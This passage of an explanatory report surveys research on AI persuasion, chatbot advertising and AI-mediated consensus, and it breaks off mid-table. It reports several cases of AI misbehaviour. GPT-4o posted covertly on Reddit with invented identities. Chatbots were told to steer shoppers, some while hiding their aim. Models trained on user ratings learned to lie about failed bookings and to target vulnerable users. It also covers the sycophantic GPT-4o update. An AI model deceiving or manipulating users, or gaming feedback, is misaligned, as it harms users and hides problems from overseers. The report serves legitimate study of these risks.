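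People were bad at noticing false claims. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. Jones and colleagues found something similar over repeated conversations. When participants never learned the correct answers, an AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. They became more sceptical of the inaccurate AI only when the researchers told them the correct answer after each conversation, and people rarely get such feedback in political arguments.

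### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. The 2026 team asked 2,782 participants about the same issues again five to ten months after their conversations. The AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

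An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they want to hear. But a single conversation in spring would have little effect left by an autumn election. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, though the studies did not test this.

### Will anyone listen?

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid, whereas a campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot for free. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group supporting Chris Taylor sent texts from an AI assistant to more than 1.1 million voters, and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 midterms that got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) includes a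 vendor's figure of 5% to 10%, but vendors have a reason to pick good examples.

Suppose the Wisconsin assistant changed the votes of 5% of the people who replied, which would be remarkable. It would win 500 votes from 1.1 million people, or about 4.5 per 10,000. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the average campaign ad wins about 1.5 per 10,000 viewers. Even a large advantage in conversation wins few votes when 99 people in 100 ignore the message.

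Chatbots could still be attractive because they may cost less. A study summarised by Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, estimates that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with chatbots and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The study also concludes that traditional methods are currently easier to expand. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, expects attention to remain the bottleneck for the foreseeable future.

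Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence about conversational AI, because most of the money bought ordinary one-way ads. Polling errors that large can also have many causes, which would hide a half-point effect.

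A covert experiment on Reddit, however, suggests that AI can persuade better than most people. Researchers from Zurich had GPT-4o post in a forum where users invite others to change their minds. According to Linch, its accounts did better than about 98% of human users. The readers were unpaid, and other users could join the argument. But the AI also invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so its success reflects deception as well as skill with arguments. Its audience had also asked for counterarguments.

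Linch thinks AI is between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion overall, giving more weight to its apparent lack of impact in the world than to the experiments. That judgement covers many more skills than the experiments do, such as diplomacy and building relationships, so AI could easily be superhuman in a 14-minute text chat and mediocre at the rest.

### Voices and opponents

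Much persuasion happens aloud. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that AI could also persuade people by voice, but the voice group had only 24 participants and there were no human persuaders for comparison. If AI's lead comes from supplying facts quickly, it should be smaller in speech, since a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say. Canvassers may also be more persuasive in person than when typing to strangers. The contest also did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, or friends whom the listener already trusts.

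In the contest with experts, nobody argued against the AI while it was trying to persuade the listener, either. In an election, a rival would dispute its claims or attack its motives. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a mild version of this with 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT tried to correct a mistaken belief each participant held about economic policy. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party reduced its effect by 28%. An opponent who could rebut each claim might reduce the effect more, particularly when nearly a third of the claims are false.

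### Where the skill comes from

AI is now superhuman at persuading willing strangers in text conversations, if superhuman means, as it does for ads and feeds, having a greater effect per contact than the best human persuaders. Its sentences are no better than a debater's, but it writes more than five times as many words per reply and has about one and a half times the effect. It loses this lead when it has to write at human speed. Fitting more facts into the same quarter of an hour is still a real advantage, because listeners have limited patience.

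The models that beat the debaters were general-purpose systems that researchers turned into persuaders with written instructions alone. Their skill did not come from ranking ads or feeds, so the result supports a different claim from the usual one about Facebook's algorithm. Personal profiles of the kind that advertisers collect added less than half a point. Spending on clicks and purchases has produced systems that operate at superhuman scale, but the best evidence that AI can persuade better than people comes from technology that companies built mostly for other purposes.

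A company that logs both conversations and what users do afterwards could train a stronger reward model than any academic team could. The UK AI Security Institute keeps most of the transcripts from the 2026 study private, partly because outsiders could use them to train models to persuade.

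## What happens when advertising enters AI conversations?

OpenAI has shown ads in ChatGPT since February 2026. It places the ads below the answers and says they don't influence those answers. In an experiment on book choices, a chatbot that promoted products in its own recommendations swayed people far more than one that only listed them first. This suggests that separating ads from answers protects users more than labelling them does. Chatbots can also learn to flatter and mislead people without any advertiser, if companies train them on users' reactions.

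### How ChatGPT picks an ad

Suppose a man asks ChatGPT how to train for his first 10-kilometre race. One system writes the answer while another looks for an ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the ad system works. The system turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers, much as X does with users and posts, and finds ads that match. A language model that OpenAI post-trained for the task interprets the conversation and suggests ads. Other software checks whether each ad is relevant and likely to get a response, applies the advertiser's targeting and budget, and removes duplicates.

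An auction then sets the placement and the price. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, calls it a relevance-weighted, second-price auction and suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. As in the example of Meta's auction, a lower bid can win, here if its ad suits the conversation better. Advertisers can also pay per view or have the system aim for conversions.

The winning ad is labeled and appears below the answer, after a neutral introduction written by a different model. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence answers and that advertisers never see conversations. But OpenAI may use a person's past chats to choose ads, unless the person turns this off. It does not show ads to users it identifies as under 18, or near topics such as health and politics.

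OpenAI's ad system runs on separate services, models and code from the system that writes answers, but advertising could still influence those answers. If OpenAI chose between two versions of its answering model partly by how much ad revenue each brought in, advertising would shape the answers without any ad reaching the model. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, which would rule out choosing models that way, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

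### Reach and revenue

ChatGPT began showing ads on 9 February 2026 to logged-in American adults on the Free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day, and the more expensive plans have no ads. By October the ads had reached 89 countries, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week.

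OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that tens of thousands of advertisers were using the platform and that revenue had reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion, which is the current pace extended over a year. The run rate had been $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*.

This growth is fast, but revenue is still less than a dollar a year per weekly user. OpenAI's goals are $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). With today's audience, the 2030 goal would require about $83 per user. EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* reports that only 20% of weekly users show what OpenAI calls "commercial intent". OpenAI has also signed deals with two advertising technology companies to fill unused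 ad space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. To reach its 2030 goal, OpenAI would probably need far more advertisers and more effective ads, which creates pressure to change the current format.

It is not known how much the ads change behaviour. OpenAI cites an online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, but that revenue may include many purchases people would have made anyway.

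Other companies have made different choices, which *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares. Google shows ads above and below its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and in some countries it also shows ads within them. Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads, including sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that the user did not ask for.

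### A chatbot that sells books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested what could happen if a company dropped this separation. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Software randomly picked a fifth of the titles they saw and treated them as sponsored.

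Participants used one of five versions of the shop, with about 400 people in each:

- **Search placement:** an ordinary search page that put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results, without a label.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and described them all neutrally.
- **Chat persuasion:** the same chatbot, with an instruction to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
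- **Persuasion with disclosure:** the same, plus a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.
- **Hidden persuasion:** the persuading chatbot, with an instruction to conceal what it was doing.

Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models from different companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ significantly between the models.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
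|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with disclosure | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing search with a chatbot that placed sponsored books first, but wasn't told to promote them, did not significantly change how often people chose them (a 4.4 percentage point increase, *p* = 0.59). Telling the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books raised the rate by another 34.4 points.

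Disclosure reduced the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which could be chance. The standard errors are consistent with a reduction of up to about 12 points, but even then nearly half of the participants would have chosen a sponsored book. The two versions also ran a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly weaker than one within a single experiment. Not having the chatbot sell the books had about six times the effect of labelling them, so keeping ads out of the answers matters more than labelling them. The study did not test a separate ad below a neutral answer, as in ChatGPT, and the closest match is chat placement.

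### What people noticed and what they kept

To measure detection, the researchers asked participants whether the shop had favoured any books, and which ones. Each participant's accuracy score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Scores were low mostly because only 22.3% of those who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias. Among those who did, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

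Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant difference between any two versions. Salvi and colleagues see this as a sign of genuine conviction, since people who had merely complied should have been more likely to take the money. But about two-thirds took the dollar, so many participants may not have cared much which book they chose, which would have made their choice easier to redirect.

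After choosing, participants learned what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and could change their choice between the book and the dollar. In the three persuasion versions, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, equal to roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. It fell by 3.2 points with chat placement and by a non-significant 1.2 points with search. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that the labels had not made the chatbot's aim clear.

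The 39-point shift is far larger than the effect of the Facebook ads, which caused one purchase per 5,000 viewers, but everyone in this study had come to pick a book, and the software repeatedly showed them sponsored ones. The chatbot did not increase the number of people who preferred a book to a dollar, although the researchers had predicted it would. It moved demand from some titles to others. A publisher would pay for that, but the result does not show that a chatbot can make people want things they had no interest in.

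### Selling by neglect

In the political conversations with AI, persuasion grew with the number of facts, but the book-selling chatbots worked differently. They described sponsored books in less analytical language and used 67 more words on average. They also added warnings and reservations about the other books, or gave them flat descriptions that offered no reason to read them. Both tactics predicted sponsored choices more strongly than any form of praise did. However, the researchers did not vary the tactics at random, so other features of the conversations could explain part of the link.

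The chatbot rarely invented facts, so a fact-checker who looked only for false claims would miss most of the steering. A chatbot can steer people with true statements by describing some books more enthusiastically than others. When told to hide its aim, the chatbot described the other books more fully, and its lead over chat placement shrank from about 34 points to about 14.

Books are cheap, and people may be more careful when buying a laptop or taking out a loan. Repeated use could make people more trusting or more suspicious. Real advertising could also be more persuasive than the study's, because the study picked sponsored books at random, while a real advertiser could promote those that suit the reader.

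Some evidence suggests that models will also push expensive products. Wu and colleagues gently instructed 23 models to favour a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) re-examined this result and found that, in twelve models, a user could defeat the sponsored recommendation by asking for a table in a prompt of about thirty tokens, roughly a sentence or two. This may work because a table gives every option the same space, which makes it hard to play down the alternatives.

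### Talking to the advertiser's agent

OpenAI is also testing conversational ads. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents in September 2026, which let someone who clicks an ad start a conversation with an AI agent that the business sponsors. 최 (2026) reported in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that the test involves some American advertisers, and that OpenAI labels these conversations as ads and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's original chat.

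The man training for his race could therefore get neutral advice from ChatGPT, click on a shoe shop's ad, and spend ten minutes with an agent meant to sell him shoes. He would know whose agent it was, as he would with a shop assistant, and he could go back to ChatGPT for a second opinion. The book buyers lacked these protections. But more than half of the book buyers who saw a warning and labels still chose sponsored titles, so knowing about a commercial aim may not weaken the persuasion much.

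In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) compared the first ChatGPT ads with the simple formats that Google and Facebook started with, and expected a much more sophisticated system within a few years. He noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and ways for businesses to interact with users. Sponsored Agents arrived seven months later. They are consistent with OpenAI's promise about answers, but that promise still allows a good deal of AI persuasion elsewhere in the app.

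### Training on what an audience chooses

In these experiments, researchers told the models to sell. A company could get a similar result without that instruction by training a model on data about which messages succeed. Meta trained AdLlama this way, using real clicks. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether this kind of training makes models less honest.

The experiment used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 1,024 electronics products, a model wrote competing sales pitches. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated customers with different biographies, who commented on the pitches and chose one. One training method taught the model to write more like the pitch that most customers preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked pitches for a new set of products against the real product descriptions.

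El and Zou summarise the result as a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure means that the trained model won 56.3% of contests against its untrained version, since nobody bought anything. The two figures also come from different training methods:

| Model and training | Contests won against untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation, before and after |
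|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, with text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, with text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

The 14.0% rise is therefore about three extra misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's pitches became less honest, but its sales hardly improved.

The same methods had larger but less consistent effects on social media posts. With text feedback, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. In simulated election campaigns, disinformation rose by roughly a quarter in both models. The models became less honest even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

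Only one check involved real people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), they said the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback would make them more likely to buy than the pitch from the untrained version. This shows that a model can learn to appeal to people by training on simulated customers, though the misleading claims may not be what appealed to them. Most of the results point in a worrying direction, but the effect on sales pitches is too small to support the idea that competition reliably makes models deceptive.

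### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Chatbot companies also collect ratings from users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on such ratings from simulated users. The simulated users rated the model's replies, and training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The researchers then repeated the cycle with the new model.

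Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the tool and gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when a user wanted approval for them.

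The researchers then made only some of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and treated everyone else properly. Invented figures show why training would favour this:

| Strategy | Thumbs-up from the 98% | Thumbs-up from the 2% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
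| Encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for the 2% only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Targeting vulnerable people raises the average by only 1.4 points, but a large platform could detect a gain that small in A/B tests and count it as an improvement. Someone who checked a random sample of conversations would see good advice 98% of the time.

Two remedies were only partly effective. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a company false confidence. Using another model to filter out bad conversations before training worked somewhat better, though in some cases the trained model learned subtler manipulation.

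The study used simulated users, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. They call part of the set-up unrealistic, particularly users who have a good experience after taking harmful advice. The study shows that ordinary training can teach a model to find and exploit vulnerable users if their ratings reward it. Simulations can't show how many real users rate replies this way.

### The GPT-4o update

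A milder case involved real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Training combines several reward signals, such as those for correctness and safety, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model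 based on the other results.

OpenAI's account is better evidence about the real world than either simulation, but weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and offered its explanation as an early assessment. The account confirms that ratings and A/B tests can favour a version that the company soon judges to be worse for users. It does not report any deliberate targeting of vulnerable users or any plan by the model to deceive.

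### Do subscriptions remove the incentive?

ChatGPT carried no ads in April 2025, when a change made it please users at their expense, so a chatbot can develop this behavior without advertising. The episode does not isolate the effect of subscriptions either, because most popular services want growth however they are funded, and OpenAI did not say that it made the change to keep subscribers.

An AI company that earns its money from subscriptions, and nothing from shoe shops, has no reason to favour one shop's shoes or play down the alternatives. It also has less reason to prolong conversations, because every message from a flat-fee subscriber adds to its computing costs, whereas with ads each extra exchange is another chance to show one.

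But the company still gains when people stay. If a fixed share of subscribers renews each month, the average subscription lasts:

months = 1 / (1 − renewal rate)

Subscriptions change a chatbot company's incentive from selling to retention. If the monthly renewal rate rises from 90% to 91%, the average subscription lengthens from 10 months to about 11, and revenue per subscriber rises by 11%. The company could gain that point by making the chatbot's answers more accurate or by having it always take the user's side, and revenue would rise by the same amount either way.

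An incentive to keep users is usually better for them than an incentive to sell to them, because users can cancel a service that treats them badly, while most of the book buyers never noticed the sales pitch. The option to cancel protects users less when they keep using something against their own wishes, as many did in the experiments on phone use. OpenAI has both incentives with ChatGPT Go, whose users pay and also see ads.

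OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement on the April update, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Rewarding a model for satisfaction over months would discourage flattery that people soon tire of. It would also increase the reward for changing users, including by making them dependent on the model. Similarly, optimizing a feed over many evenings increases the reward for giving someone a taste for scandal.

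## How good is AI at helping groups agree, and is it behind?

AI can already help small groups find statements that most of their members accept. In an experiment published in 2024, people preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators, whereas AI didn't beat expert persuaders until 2026. Consensus-building AI trails ad and feed software mainly in use, because that software reaches far more people and has a longer record of measured effects.

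### From private opinions to a shared statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Like a mediator who meets each party separately, the machine deals with participants individually, and they never talk to one another.

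Suppose five people in Britain are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16, one of the study's sample questions. The process takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person spends five minutes writing down their opinion in private, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads the five opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
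4. Software counts the predicted rankings as votes and selects the best candidates.
5. The five people rank these themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner.
6. The machine drafts and selects new statements using the critiques, the opinions and the first winner. The group ranks these too, then chooses between the old winner and the new one.

Some invented rankings show how the vote count can favour a compromise. Three of the five want to lower the age and two want to keep it at 18. The candidates are "lower it" (A), "keep it" (B) and "lower it for local elections first" (C):

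| People | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporters | A | C | B |
| One supporter | C | A | B |
| Two opponents | B | C | A |

If only first choices counted, A and B would tie and C would come last. But three of the five people prefer C to A, and three prefer C to B. The machine uses the Schulze method, which picks any statement that beats each of the others one-on-one, so C wins. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters because a language model tends to produce many of them.

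The reward model does much the same job as the models that score ads and videos, but it makes a separate prediction for each member of the group. Selection mattered most, as it did in Kuaishou's feed. When the researchers tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated vote contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed.

### The machine against human mediators

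To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group liked best. The other five saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

The machine's statements were longer than the human mediators', averaging 126 words compared with 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside readers found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions. The human mediators were amateurs, so the experiment doesn't show how the machine compares with professionals.

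The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. Their index of agreement is the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a five-person group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. In the main experiments, with 1,692 people, the index rose by about 8 points on average, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

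Agreement did not change in 75 other groups, whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. The statements therefore had an effect that reading other people's views did not. But the members of these groups did not talk to one another, so the result does not show whether the machine is better than an ordinary conversation. Views also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from mediation itself.

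A mediator could raise agreement by ignoring the minority. Tessler and colleagues checked for this by measuring where each statement fell between the two sides' opinions. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements. That weight rose to 36% in the statements written after the critiques. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

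The researchers repeated the process with 200 people representative of the UK population, in a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023. Opinions across the groups moved in a common direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly did not hear from experts, as a normal one would, and the machine does not check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed may agree on something false.

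### Joining a live discussion

AI can also take part in a group's conversation. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of this with 879 people. Groups of three had to divide a budget among three charities. Each member proposed a split, chatted with the group by text for five minutes, and then proposed a split again. The proposals determined how the researchers gave away $7,200, and groups that agreed more had more influence on the result.

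The larger study, with 675 people, compared two AI facilitators with no facilitator. One summarised the discussion, and the other asked questions when, for example, the group agreed too quickly or gave no reasons. Neither raised agreement significantly, though the estimates were positive. The groups had little room to improve, since the median agreement score after the first discussion was already 91 out of 100.

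Participants nonetheless preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts show that messages were no more evenly spread among the three members when an AI was present, and that people sent slightly fewer of them (14 per discussion instead of 15).

The facilitators also changed where the money went. Groups with the questioning facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women a share 5.5 percentage points lower than groups without a facilitator did, and groups with the summarising facilitator gave a share 3.8 points lower. Parisi and colleagues think this happened because the facilitators kept repeating members' proposals, including unusual ones, which gave those proposals extra weight. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the exact figures need confirmation. The result is still worrying because a facilitator that everyone took to be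 neutral shifted real money without raising agreement.

These results are less encouraging than those for the Habermas Machine, for several possible reasons. DeepMind trained the Habermas Machine specifically for mediation, whereas the facilitators were small general-purpose models with written instructions. Splitting money among charities is also less contentious than immigration policy. Most importantly, the comparison groups in the charity studies could talk to one another and reached a high level of agreement without help.

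Better facilitators may be possible. The most common complaint about the summarising facilitator was that it interrupted too much. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), a facilitator that learned its own instructions matched an expert one on every measured task outcome, with 24.7% fewer messages.

### Bridging in Community Notes

Bridging (ranking by approval from people who usually disagree) can work with much larger groups because it doesn't require a discussion. The best-known example is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which notes all users see.

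The algorithm predicts every rating with a formula from *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper that uses the system's original name:

predicted rating = baseline + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline reflects how often raters find notes helpful in general, and the rater term reflects how generous a particular rater is. The viewpoint match is positive if the rater and the note lean the same way and negative if they lean in opposite directions. The note term is the helpfulness that the other parts cannot explain, and X shows a note to everyone if this term is at least 0.40. The algorithm infers which side a rater is on from the notes that person has rated as helpful.

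Suppose a politician posts a misleading figure about taxes, and two volunteers write notes. Note A mocks the politician and note B links to the official statistics. Of the 1,000 raters, 900 belong to a camp that dislikes the politician (viewpoint −1) and 100 to a camp that likes him (viewpoint +1). The baseline is 0.30, and for simplicity all rater terms are zero:

| | Critics who find it helpful | Supporters who find it helpful | All raters | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
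|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 95% | 15% | 87% | −0.40 | 0.25 |
| Note B | 80% | 70% | 79% | −0.05 | 0.45 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.95 for critics and 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.40 = 0.15 for supporters, which matches the ratings. A simple vote would choose note A because critics outnumber supporters nine to one. Bridging attributes most of note A's popularity to its viewpoint, so it shows note B instead.

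The real model also penalises large values. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the penalty is five times as heavy on the rater and note terms as on the viewpoints. When either quality or shared viewpoint could account for a note's popularity, the model therefore tends to attribute it to viewpoint, so a note that only one camp has rated is unlikely to reach 0.40.

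*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that Community Notes uses a form of collaborative filtering, the technique behind social media recommendation. Community Notes estimates how well a note matches a person, much as a feed does for posts, but then sets that estimate aside. Consensus-building can therefore borrow directly from the technology that companies developed for recommendation.

One weakness of X's model is that it places everyone on a single axis, a choice that *Two Fault Lines* (2026) says is meant to avoid fitting noise in the data. A note that unites the two ends of that axis might still divide people on another question, such as religion. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied the method outside social media, to find statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders both supported.

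### Speed, coverage and effect

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimated how notes affected the spread of posts on X, using 40,078 posts from spring 2023. It compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of similar posts for which volunteers had proposed a note that never appeared. Once a note was visible, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than it would have without one, but over a post's whole life the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%.

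The overall effect is smaller because most notes arrive late. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) found that a misleading post gets half its reposts within 5.75 hours, and that only 13.5% of helpful notes were visible by then. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) estimates that notes reduce reposts overall by 16% to 21%, while *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no significant effect from the system's introduction. Notes also do not seem to reduce later misleading posts by the users they correct (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026).

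Most misleading posts never get a note. In the 2023 data, 16.9% of the posts for which someone proposed a note ended up with one. Meta has since adopted a similar system, which on Instagram covered 3% of the posts that one fact-checking website had debunked (Mantzarlis 2026, *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*).

AI is now increasing the supply of Community Notes on X. X has let outside developers run AI note writers since September 2025, though human volunteers still decide which notes appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes shown each day by 86%. X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026, using only 22% of all ratings.

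X's AI note writer uses a version of the Grok language model with extra post-training on Community Notes data. It drafts several notes, other models reject those that volunteers are unlikely to find helpful, and another model withdraws notes that are getting poor ratings. X now tunes a language model for approval from opposing camps, much as Meta trained AdLlama on clicks.

An AI writer had less success in an outside test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). Volunteers' ratings made 13.1% of its notes visible, compared with 18.0% of human-written notes. But the AI's notes tended to arrive later and so collected fewer ratings. A smaller share of them were also rated unhelpful (1.1%, compared with 4.1% of human-written notes).

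### Larger groups and AI delegates

The Habermas Machine's developers tested it only on groups of up to five. In larger groups, searching for statements that everyone endorses could produce bland ones, and a summary of 1,000 opinions would be hard to check for accuracy. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage, but the researchers have not yet tested the idea.

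On Polis, an older online tool, people write short statements and vote on each other's, and software groups those who vote alike and shows where the groups agree or differ. Polis works well for large groups but makes little use of people's reasons. Fish and colleagues developed generative social choice, a theory of how to find a set of statements that represents people's written opinions in proportion, rather than one statement for everybody. Roughly, if a fifth of a group shares a view, a set of five statements should include one for them.

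All these methods still take up people's time. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and joins discussions while they are away. It writes an opinion for the user, can propose a statement for the group, and ranks the proposals. The site then counts the rankings with the Schulze method. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations.

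The agents do not seem to represent their users very faithfully. The opinions they wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing users about the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649, where 1 means identical). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Users can correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents had ever revised one. People who delegate to save time may also be unlikely to check what their agents say for them.

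Simulating people without consulting them can also be misleading. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the initial answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups, and had the agents discuss it instead. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51.1% ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the AI groups simulating them, or 95.6% when the model reasoned before answering.

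Shao then replaced the letters and numbers in the puzzle with words, so that the model could not recall the well-known answer. The reasoning groups still agreed 98.7% of the time, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. The study used one puzzle and mostly one model. On a subjective task, the simulated groups agreed too little rather than too much. A developer who tests a mediator only on simulated people could therefore badly misjudge how well it works.

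### Comparing the two by date

The claim that consensus-building lags combines at least three comparisons, which come out differently:

| | Persuasion | Consensus-building |
|---|---|---|
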